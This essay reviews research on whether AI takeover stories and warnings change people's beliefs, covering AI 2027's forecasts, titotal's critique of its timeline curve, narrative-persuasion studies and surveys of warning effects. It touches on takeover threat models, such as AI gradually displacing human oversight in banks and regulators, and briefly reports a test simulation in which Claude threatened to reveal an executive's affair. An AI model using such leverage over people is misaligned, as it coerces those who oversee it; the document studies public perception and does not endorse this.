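The title of AI 2027 caused a separate misunderstanding. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode) for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people do. The median is the date by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, and it comes after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo said his median had been 2028 and recalled Lifland's as 2030 or 2032. The authors added a note about this to AI 2027 in November 2025, seven months after publication.

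Readers who took 2027 as a firm date made a mistake that the format encourages, because a story has to happen in some year and *AI 2027* has that year in its title. Lifland said people focused on the year more than the team had anticipated, although he also thought that many had rightly concluded that AGI could come soon.

Kokotajlo later moved his median forecast for AGI to about 2030. He put the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, in late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the automated coder forecast earlier, to mid-2028. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained of substantial errors in press coverage of the earlier delay, including an article in The Guardian.

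In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. It estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. In the scenario, China merged its AI projects into one by mid-2026, but this didn't appear to have happened. The biggest error was overestimating how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, which fits the polls in which few voters call it a top issue.

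This record is evidence that the early chapters of AI 2027 were more than a good story, but those chapters mostly extended existing trends. AI 2027 warned that its uncertainty grew substantially after 2026, and a correct guess about coding tools is little evidence for its scenario of a biological weapon in 2030.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The physicist titotal (2025) wrote the most detailed criticism of the forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. It concerns the calculations published alongside the story, which estimate when AI will outdo human programmers.

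One of the two methods uses an AI's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes 80 percent of the time. This starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months. In the version that got about 40 percent of the weight, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Adding up all the doublings gives

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

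So after 45 months the time horizon has doubled infinitely many times. titotal pointed out that even an AI that could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day. The forecast uses the curve only until it reaches a threshold, so the curve doesn't have to make sense beyond that. Still, titotal argued that such a strange curve needs strong evidence, and found little.

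The data can't show which curve is right, because there were only 11 measurements. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, and both fitted closely. One predicts an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Then titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data, each supported by a different argument. Their forecasts for the arrival of superhuman programmers range from less than a year away to never.

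titotal had no objection to rough models or to science fiction. The complaint was about attaching one to the other and promoting the result as rigorous research, when people were already basing life decisions on it. This is a version of the earthquake problem. The graphs made the story look well founded, and the story made one of many possible curves easy to believe.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward and agreed to fix several mistakes. They still considered superhuman programmers by 2027 a serious possibility and thought their model was the best available. They first said the criticism wouldn't move their median much, then added that it plausibly might. Lifland later told Filan that titotal had made some good points about the model but was too dismissive of this kind of work.

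Other responses took intermediate positions. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique, and its author had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes the challenge but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

titotal is right that the curve was a weak basis for a date. But a weak model doesn't make an early date wrong, and progress since then has stayed closer to the scenario than several of the six curves would suggest. The wide range of curves is a reason to spread one's estimate over many years, including some very near ones. A story can't do that, whoever writes it.

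Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas AI 2027 was an attempt to guess what would happen. Alexander rewrote it afterwards to make it more engaging. In a comment on *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, someone who had worked on the project said that few accessible works try harder to be compelling only if their claims are true. This is fair for the dated predictions, which will embarrass the people who made them if they fail, but less so for the prose, because good writing would have made a false scenario more gripping too.

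### When a vivid story helps

Yudkowsky has warned about this for years. His *Conjunction Fallacy* discusses the Istanbul forecasters and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. His essay *Burdensome Details* recommends questioning each detail separately. If someone describes a nanotechnology war that begins when China breaks a treaty, one should ask how they know it will be China. The same question applies to the theft in *AI 2027*, though one could answer that the scenario had to name someone.

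*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* argues that people who start a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* treat the film as though it had happened. A screenwriter chose those events because they made a good film, so they aren't a sample of what AI might do. Even someone who rejects the film may then consider only whether robots will attack us with guns.

There is also a good case for using stories. People tend to underestimate the probability of events that have never happened, because they have nothing to picture. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". If a catastrophe has no precedent, an estimate made without a story may be too low.

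Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed how large that distortion can be. They gave people a chart of reasons a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition, and asked how often each was the cause. People with the full chart put about 8 percent of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the chart, that figure rose only to 14 percent, although it should have risen to about 47 percent to cover the missing causes. Experienced mechanics also failed to make up for what was missing.

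People who say AI has no way to take over the world may be in the same position as someone holding the shortened chart. A story that adds a missing route corrects their estimate, even if they then give that route too much weight. The correction is most likely to be sound when the listener hadn't thought of the route and can check each link in it. The story is more likely to mislead someone who had already counted that route and now only pictures it more vividly. The same film could therefore improve some viewers' judgement and worsen others', and an average rise in the stated probability of AI catastrophe wouldn't show how many viewers were in each group.

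After people read AI 2027, it would help to ask them separately how many of 100 possible futures would roughly follow that path and how many would involve humans losing control by any path. The first number should be very small, even for people who think the second is large.

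## Immersion in a story and its bearing on one's own life

Readers can be absorbed in a story about an AI takeover that seems irrelevant to their own lives, or bored by one that describes their own workplace. Researchers have tried to find out whether absorption or personal relevance does more to change people's minds.

### Getting lost in a story

Someone deep in a novel may not notice another person coming into the room. Green and Brock (2000) studied this state, called narrative transportation, in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They described a reader whose attention, mental imagery and emotions all focus on the story, and who loses touch with the real world, including any facts that contradict the story.

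People reading an editorial know that someone wants to persuade them, so they look for objections. A story rarely states its conclusion, which leaves readers less to object to, and stopping to check every claim would make it less enjoyable. Green and Brock also drew on the idea that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes extra effort, which absorbed readers have little reason to make. Stories might also persuade by feeling like first-hand experience, or by making readers care about a character.

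To measure absorption, Green and Brock had readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. Readers scored higher if they had felt mentally involved and could picture the characters, and lower if their minds had wandered. The main test story was a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. In one comparison, students who read it averaged 74. Those who read a version in which a clown blowing bubbles gives the girl the giggles averaged 62.

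In an experiment with 97 students, the more absorbed half gave estimates about 0.4 SD higher for how often fatal stabbings happen in the United States and in Ohio malls. In another, 69 students reread the story and circled "false notes", anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled about four each, and the less absorbed half more than ten. Absorption may have made students less critical, but students who found the story unconvincing from the start would also have been less absorbed and circled more.

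Green and Brock tried to settle this by randomly giving those 69 students different instructions. Some were told to imagine being the girl's sister, and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. The instructions barely changed how absorbed the students became and had no clear effect on their beliefs. Some of those looking for difficult words said they got caught up in the story anyway. In a later experiment with 258 students and a different story, the instructions that lowered absorption also lowered agreement with what the story implied. This is better evidence that absorption affects beliefs, though readers looking for difficult words may simply think less about a story's implications.

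Telling readers that the story was true or invented made little difference to how absorbed they were or to most of their beliefs. Labelling a film about an AI takeover as fiction may therefore not stop viewers from drawing conclusions about real AI.

### Stories against statistics and plain argument

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experimental comparisons of films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. People who watched or heard a story were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to its message than people who got no message or an unrelated one. With a difference of that size, the average person in the story group agrees with the message more strongly than about 59 percent of the comparison group do.

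The average effect was 0.32 SD in laboratories but 0.11 SD in field experiments, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only four comparisons measured whether stories change how important people think an issue is, and their average effect of 0.16 SD was not statistically significant. There is therefore little evidence here on whether stories could raise AI's low rank among voters' priorities.

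It is easy to do better than no message, so a campaigner deciding what to write needs to know whether a story works better than the same information without one. In the 14 comparisons that tested this, Rahmani and colleagues found an average advantage of 0.23 SD for stories, but the plausible range ran from −0.13 to 0.60. This average is similar to the one for stories compared with no message, but the two come from different sets of experiments, so their similarity doesn't show that plain information has no effect. The researchers suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them, which experiments that give everyone a message can't detect.

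Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found a smaller but clearer advantage for stories. Across 14 studies, nearly all about health, stories beat non-narrative messages by 0.14 SD immediately afterwards. The advantage was 0.17 for attitudes and 0.16 for intentions, but only 0.02 for beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues also found practically no difference for beliefs (0.01), though with a wide margin of error.

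*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions. But *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories in environmental messages raised people's perception of risk as well as their intentions.

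*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 61 papers, offers a way to reconcile such results. Anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when a threat was severe, concerned health or affected the reader personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, did not concern health or affected other people.

An AI takeover has features of both kinds of case. It would be severe, but it isn't a health issue, and many readers probably imagine it happening to other people in a later decade. There are also no statistics on past takeovers, so the alternative to a story is usually a general argument or a survey of experts. Stories have shown their smallest advantage over plain information in changing beliefs, and a stated probability of AI catastrophe is a belief.

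### Writing a story about yourself

A published story can show how a disaster would affect someone, but it can't mention each reader's job or commute. *The As-If Machine* tests a way to personalise the story. People fill in a form about their lives, and a language model writes the opening of a story in which some event disrupts their day. They then continue the story themselves. In the background, the system has also predicted how the event would affect them and drafted a plot. Whenever they pause, it suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

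In early tests, users objected when the system told them what they were feeling, so the researchers instructed it to describe only events and surroundings. In the experiments, participants accepted about one in six suggestions. The amount of the system's text they accepted was unrelated to how much closer the risk felt or to their policy views.

In the first experiment, in April 2026, 1,007 American adults each did one of three tasks, assigned at random. One group spent six minutes writing about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. The second read an existing story about a girl whose cancer an experimental therapy had cured. The third used the first group's writing system to write an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours.

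The second experiment, in August, had 894 participants and followed the same plan. The personal stories were about a cyberattack on satellites, and the reading group got a scenario from a NATO workshop about such an attack.

Afterwards, participants rated psychological closeness, the opposite of psychological distance. For example, they rated how relevant the issue felt to their lives. They also gave their views on policy. The table shows the differences between groups in standard deviations (SD). The differences between the expert-written story and the unrelated writing can be derived from the other figures.

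| Topic and comparison | Closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: own story vs expert story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding: own story vs unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Science funding: expert story vs unrelated writing | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Satellite attack: own story vs expert story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attack: own story vs unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |
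| Satellite attack: expert story vs unrelated writing | 0.52 | 0.12 |

When people wrote about their own lives, both issues felt closer to them, by almost the same amount. Most of the change came from fewer people saying that the issue had very little to do with them. Policy attitudes changed much more for satellites. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who wrote about an attack rated the personal importance of satellite security at 83, compared with 72 for those who read the NATO scenario and 69 for those who wrote about something else.

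The researchers think the difference arose because people already had settled views on science funding. Over two years, 493 American national news stories mentioned science funding, and 17 mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Political ideology also explained more of people's views on science funding than of their views on space cybersecurity.

The questions may also have affected the results. One of the two attitude items on science funding asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and imagining a wait for a doctor gives no reason to change that answer. The satellite experiment's seven items asked directly about the importance of security, spending on it and voting against politicians who would cut that spending.

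The experiments also can't show which part of the exercise worked. The group that became more concerned wrote about the issue and put themselves in the story, whereas the reading group did neither. Writing about a stranger's day without satellites might have raised concern almost as much, since people would still have had to think through the consequences.

### Relevance or immersion

The researchers combined both experiments and compared people who wrote their own stories with people who read the expert-written ones. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect came through each possible route. They estimated that closeness alone accounted for 0.15 SD of the change in attitudes, closeness making the story more absorbing accounted for another 0.05 SD, and absorption by itself accounted for almost none.

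Absorption also did little in the meta-analysis by Oschatz and Marker. Stories absorbed people 0.21 SD more than other messages did, and each SD of absorption went with 0.05 SD of persuasion. Multiplying the two gives

0.21 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01

That is a small part of an advantage of about 0.14 SD, though few studies had measured absorption and the estimate is uncertain.

So felt relevance looks like the better explanation, but the mediation analysis can't prove it, because the researchers could randomly assign which story each person wrote but not how close each person felt to the issue. People who already support science funding probably also find the issue relevant to their lives, which would make closeness look more persuasive than it is.

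The science-funding results suggest that this happened. Compared with unrelated writing, the personal stories raised closeness by 0.80 SD, and each SD of closeness went with about 0.41 SD more support for funding. If closeness caused that support, attitudes should have risen by

0.80 × 0.41 ≈ 0.33

They rose by 0.10. The calculation can only be right if something else about the exercise reduced support by 0.23 SD. That's possible, since some participants didn't believe that cuts would cause a 14-month wait, but it seems more likely that closeness has a weaker effect than the calculation assumes. The expert-written stories also give reason to doubt the calculation, because they raised closeness by about half an SD in both experiments without clearly changing attitudes.

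Relevance is also hard to separate from immersion. Green and Brock's original scale includes a statement that the events in the story are relevant to the reader's everyday life, so they counted relevance as part of immersion. *The As-If Machine* uses four statements from a shorter version and measures relevance separately, but one of the four is about picturing oneself in the scene. The analysis also assumed that closeness comes before absorption. Participants answered both sets of questions after the task, so absorption could have come first.

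### People who knew little

The stories generally had larger effects on people who had rated their familiarity with the topic at 1 or 2 out of 7. Compared with the expert-written story, writing about science funding changed this group's attitudes by 0.32 SD and everyone else's by zero. For satellites, the figures were 0.68 and 0.47 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of what the unfamiliar participants gained was probably knowledge. Many said they had discovered how much of their day, including card payments and phones, depended on satellites. Learning that is a good reason to care more about satellite security.

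But a language model had predicted these consequences, and nobody checked whether they were realistic for each participant. A few people got predictions that were plainly wrong, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died. The same system could make an invented danger feel as close as a real one.

How close a danger feels is also no evidence of how likely it is. For example, an attack on satellites doesn't become more likely because it would disrupt someone's commute. The experiments didn't measure how likely participants thought the funding cuts or the attack were, so they can't show whether personal stories would change anyone's stated probability of AI catastrophe.

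### A takeover in an ordinary day

The near-identical gains in closeness suggest that personal stories could also make an AI disaster feel closer, at least one that disrupts everyday life. The stories' effect on policy views is harder to predict. AI is constantly in the news, so if settled opinions explain the weak result for science funding, views on AI regulation may be just as hard to change. But AI takeover is a less familiar subject than regulation, and people who have never thought about it might change their minds more.

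Some participants found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and a takeover story would require them to believe much more. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students reading about a fraternity reunion, those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. But complaints about realism don't always mean that a story has failed. They were more common in the satellite experiment than in the science one, yet attitudes changed more in the satellite experiment.

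A satellite attack also suits this kind of story because it disrupts an ordinary day. The card machine stops working, the map on the phone goes blank, and the participant still has to get home. In a sudden takeover that kills everyone, the day may be normal until it ends. The participant could describe the last few minutes, but the description might not differ much from one of dying in a gas explosion.

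Extinction differs from other catastrophes in that nobody survives and no later generations are born. A story about a single day can't show this. Surveys in Britain and the United States have found that most people don't consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes out humanity, apparently because they focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. More did so when researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. A story about the reader's own death draws attention away from those consequences, so it could make extinction feel closer while obscuring the main reason to treat it as a special case.

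A gradual loss of control would be much easier to write about. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a mortgage and she appeals. One AI system refers her to another, the regulator relies on the same software as the bank, and no human at either place has the authority to overrule the software. She could recognise everything that happened that day, and she would survive it and be angry about it.

But she might finish the exercise worried about mortgages. In the science experiment, 13 percent of the substantive complaints came from people who said they had focused on their own predicament and stopped thinking about funding as a policy issue. About 17 percent in the satellite experiment said the story didn't explain how an attack caused the disruption or how policy could prevent it. The mortgage story would need to show why the bank had removed its human staff, for example because its competitors had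 done so first, and why nobody could reverse the decision.

A story may change readers' views even if they are not in it. In research by Koch and Wells (2021), summarised by the War Prevention Initiative, vivid information about the consequences of a nuclear attack made Americans less willing to support using nuclear weapons. They gave moral as well as self-interested reasons, so concern for other people may be enough to change a view on policy. However, the descriptions also informed people, and the information alone may have changed their minds.

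It's less clear whether picturing extinction would change people's priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China for *Beliefs about the end of humanity*. Participants said preventing extinction was a priority for society and deserved far more resources, and the Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent. Yet few American voters put AI among their top two issues. People seem to value preventing extinction when a researcher asks about it, but to think about other things the rest of the time.

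A story could help simply by bringing the subject to mind. *People's reactions to nuclear war* suggests that people who took action on nuclear weapons had the issue more prominently in mind than those who didn't, and had a stronger sense that political action could achieve something. A takeover story in which everyone dies whatever they do might make AI more prominent in readers' minds but weaken that sense.

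## Experiments with written and spoken warnings about AI

Few researchers have tested how warnings about AI itself change people's minds, and most of those who have used headlines, articles or a talk. The closest thing to a test of a scenario like AI 2027 is a survey in which some AI experts read a short, vivid excerpt about the near future.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

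Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as through biased decisions or misinformation. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that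 the tone would be the same for all three topics.

In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated AI's capability of causing one 0.28 points higher than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.25 points on the same scale and 0.31 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The second of these differences is smaller relative to its scale's range, at about 3 percent compared with about 6 percent.

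The 0.31 was also not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four of those would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect.

For the capability question, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone can think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a higher estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

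The next table shows what the catastrophe headlines did to ratings of AI's present harms, compared with reading nothing.

| Question about present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

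Five of the six differences are increases, the opposite of what the critics would predict. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just missed significance after the correction. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and had each person rate every harm instead of one picked at random. Even a simple average of the two results gives a fall of only about 0.16 points. The results therefore rule out a large distraction effect, but not a slight one.

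People in every group, including those who had just read about catastrophe, still thought present harms were more likely. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim is untrue. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

The cautious version is better, because some critics are worried about institutions. A parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing of the month on extinction can't spend it on biased hiring software, even though a person can worry about both. Asking individuals how they feel about headlines doesn't measure this tradeoff.

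### Several pages of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans with no background in computer science seven or eight pages about AI, followed by a reading test. One group read three warnings. The first came from a paper on catastrophic risks, and the second from a news story about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, leaving Google to speak about the dangers of AI. The third described a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

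Ninety-seven people in this group passed the reading test. Afterwards their view of AI's effect on society was 0.40 points worse on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower.

Hou and colleagues judged these changes with Bayes factors, which here show how many times more likely the answers were if the reading had an effect than if it had none. The factor was 37 for safety testing, about 147,000 for AI's effect on society, and 0.68 for the risk of humans losing control. The last figure is too close to 1 to favour either hypothesis.

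Agreement with statements about loss of control fell slightly, by 0.14 points, which is odd because the articles were largely about that danger. But before the reading, the researchers asked people whether humans might come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards, they asked whether humans might become unable to turn it off, which is a much stronger claim.

The other four groups make it possible to correct for this. They answered the same questions but read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Their agreement fell by 0.55 points on average. Subtracting that change from the warning group's gives

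−0.14 − (−0.55) = +0.41

The warnings probably made people more worried about losing control than neutral reading would have. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the same calculation gives only about 0.2 without the groups that read about recommendation systems. The other two effects also look larger in this comparison, at about half a point each, because neutral reading made people slightly more positive about AI and about safety testing. Hou and colleagues compared the warning group's answers only with its own answers before reading, which seems to have hidden part of the warnings' effect.

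The researchers were mainly interested in wording, so they had written two versions of each neutral text, one with human-like language and one without. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". When the researchers combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Using a few verbs such as "wants" to describe an AI doesn't seem to frighten readers, though it may mislead them about how the AI works.

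Either the facts in the warnings or their tone may have caused the effect, since the neutral texts had neither. The warnings also covered more than AI takeover. In the news story, Hinton's immediate worry was that AI would flood the internet with false information, and that alone could have worsened someone's view of AI's effect on society.

### Newcomers and experts

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

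*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who took a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

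How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they already knew. Of the 15 who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. The 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by an average of 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This is almost no evidence of how experts respond, because if two people change their estimates at random, both will lower them one time in four.

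The pattern among newcomers is harder to dismiss. Their first answers were probably unstable, but instability alone should have moved some up and others down. Something at the event raised the answers overall, whether the argument or a feeling that they ought to agree with the speaker.

How familiar they were beforehand is less certain than it looks, though, because they reported it only afterwards. Someone who had just heard a lot of surprising things might have decided that they had known only a little.

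These attendees had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their starting average was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers in the 2023 survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted the question. However, the researchers' version didn't mention companies continuing unimpeded. The study had no comparison group, and Soares, who was trying to persuade the audience, co-wrote the paper. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the results overstate how persuasive the event was.

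Attendees' confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That may be so, but a persuasive speaker would make people more confident whether or not the argument was right.

Experts who read warnings privately also barely changed their views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI professionals and graduate students, who were each randomly assigned one of four short readings. One was from "Situational Awareness", an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that describes rapid AI progress over the next few years. The others were a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of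 AI.

Participants rated nine statements before and after, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and the vivid excerpt did not clearly raise concern more than the news article did.

Only 87 people in Field's experiment continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically distinguishable from chance. That is more than double the average effect of stories in the meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues, so the experiment could have missed an effect of typical size.

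The comments suggest why some experts resisted. One complained that the text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to the way it extended trends on a graph, much as titotal objected to the curves behind AI 2027. Readers like these weren't absorbed in the story, and they knew enough to challenge it. Russell's drier excerpt got the best ratings for being plausible and convincing.

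Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. Forty-one percent of those less familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the term well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

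This fits the results for the Harvard newcomers, but people who are already worried could also be more likely to read about AI safety. The survey also included professional safety researchers, who know the terms and chose the job partly because they take the risk seriously. The experiment is better evidence of how reading affects people's views, and the experts' views hardly changed in it.

A scenario may affect readers differently if they have to make a decision in it. In a pilot with 42 people from a chat group for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common subject, about half first imagined being the US president. In the scenario, China was about to give a rapidly improving AI control of its military, and advisers recommended an immediate attack, which 38 percent ordered. Afterwards, those who had imagined being president gave higher chances than the others to four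 kinds of cooperation between the two countries, such as inspecting each other's AI laboratories (28 versus 23 percent).

The pilot included so few people that its result is only a reason to run a bigger test. When about 40 people from a broader American sample considered a similar crisis, their attitudes to cooperation didn't clearly change. The pilot also didn't measure how likely participants thought an AI catastrophe was.

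### Arguments and counterarguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one short argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again. The group also found out by accident how much it can matter that people who read a warning come across someone who disagrees with it, as most do in ordinary life.

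In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate after reading an argument for AI risk, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered their estimate said they found the argument fairly compelling. The pollsters eventually suspected that the counterarguments printed underneath had caused the decreases. When they removed these, estimates rose slightly overall. In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and the average increased by about 1.3 points.

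Even that increase is uncertain. Twenty percent of 500 is 100 people and 15 percent is 75, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. Chance would produce the first round's fall only about one time in eighty, but the pollsters compared separate rounds, which may have differed in other ways, rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not.

It may be reasonable for a counterargument to reverse an argument's effect, although one reader of the results called this embarrassing. Most people have come across the idea of dangerous machines in films, so another argument for it may tell them little, while the objections may be new to them.

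The same reader suggested printing a response under each counterargument. The Harvard event had a somewhat similar format, in which Kestin raised objections and Soares answered them, and estimates there went up. The two audiences were so different that this proves little, but researchers could easily test the idea by randomly assigning people to read an argument alone, with an objection, or with an objection and a reply.

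AI Impacts also included a dummy argument. It was introduced like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising estimates. Asking people whether an argument is compelling therefore seems to be a poor way to find out whether it changes their minds.

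The three arguments that raised estimates most were about human conflicts of interest, dangerous tools and speed. Arguments about AI as a rival species or as a capable agent with bad goals ranked lower. This is mildly encouraging for Critch, who built his case on speed. But only about 45 people read each argument, so the order could easily change in another poll.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. The argument was that experts see a substantial chance, such as 5 percent, of human extinction. Before reading anything, people in these polls had given an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11. As another reader pointed out, the expert figure may have lowered their estimates, since someone who starts at 11 percent and learns that experts say 5 has a reason to worry less.

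### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Warning | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 American and British adults | Five headlines | AI's perceived capability of catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale | The clearest effect is on a question that mixes "could" with "will" |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans without computing backgrounds | Seven or eight pages of articles | View of AI's social effect down 0.40, confidence in testing down 0.32 | Before-and-after analysis, partly with different questions |
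| Field | 87 AI experts | One of three short warnings or a news article | No clear difference | About 22 people per text |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event | Talk, conversation and questions | Average estimate up from 50.5 to 56.9 percent | Self-selected audience, no comparison group, speaker co-wrote the paper |
| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | One short argument | Average estimate up 1.3 points without counterarguments | Informal, with about 45 people per argument |

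Percentage points don't mean the same thing at different starting points, which is one reason the last two rows don't show that a talk is five times as persuasive as a written argument. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, are easier to compare. The Harvard average went from odds of 50.5 ÷ 49.5, or 1.02, to odds of 56.9 ÷ 43.1, or 1.32, an increase by a factor of about 1.3.

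Now take someone who starts at 11 percent, the median in the AI Impacts polls. Their odds are 11 ÷ 89, or 0.124. Multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.161, which is a probability of

0.161 ÷ 1.161 ≈ 14 percent

So an argument as strong as the Harvard event would move this person by 3 points instead of 6. The event also lasted about an hour, while the AI Impacts participants read one short text.

The way researchers collect answers also affects the results. At Harvard, people chose between seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. Moving from 59 to 61 percent would have counted as a rise of 20 points, because it crosses from the "40–60%" range to the "60–80%" range, while moving from 41 to 59 percent would have counted as no change. These errors may partly cancel out in a large group, but this one had only 89 people.

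In the AI Impacts polls, people who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions than people who chose from buttons, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. The button group gave lower estimates from the start. Two of the buttons covered chances below 5 percent, which may have made a low answer seem more normal.

Researchers can also find a bigger effect if they ask people directly whether their views have changed. Wilson reports a pilot in which 52 percent of people said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risks after a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. When AI Impacts asked the same question before and after people read a text, 20 percent gave a higher answer the second time. The different texts may explain some of the gap, but a direct question also makes it more obvious which answer the researchers hope for.

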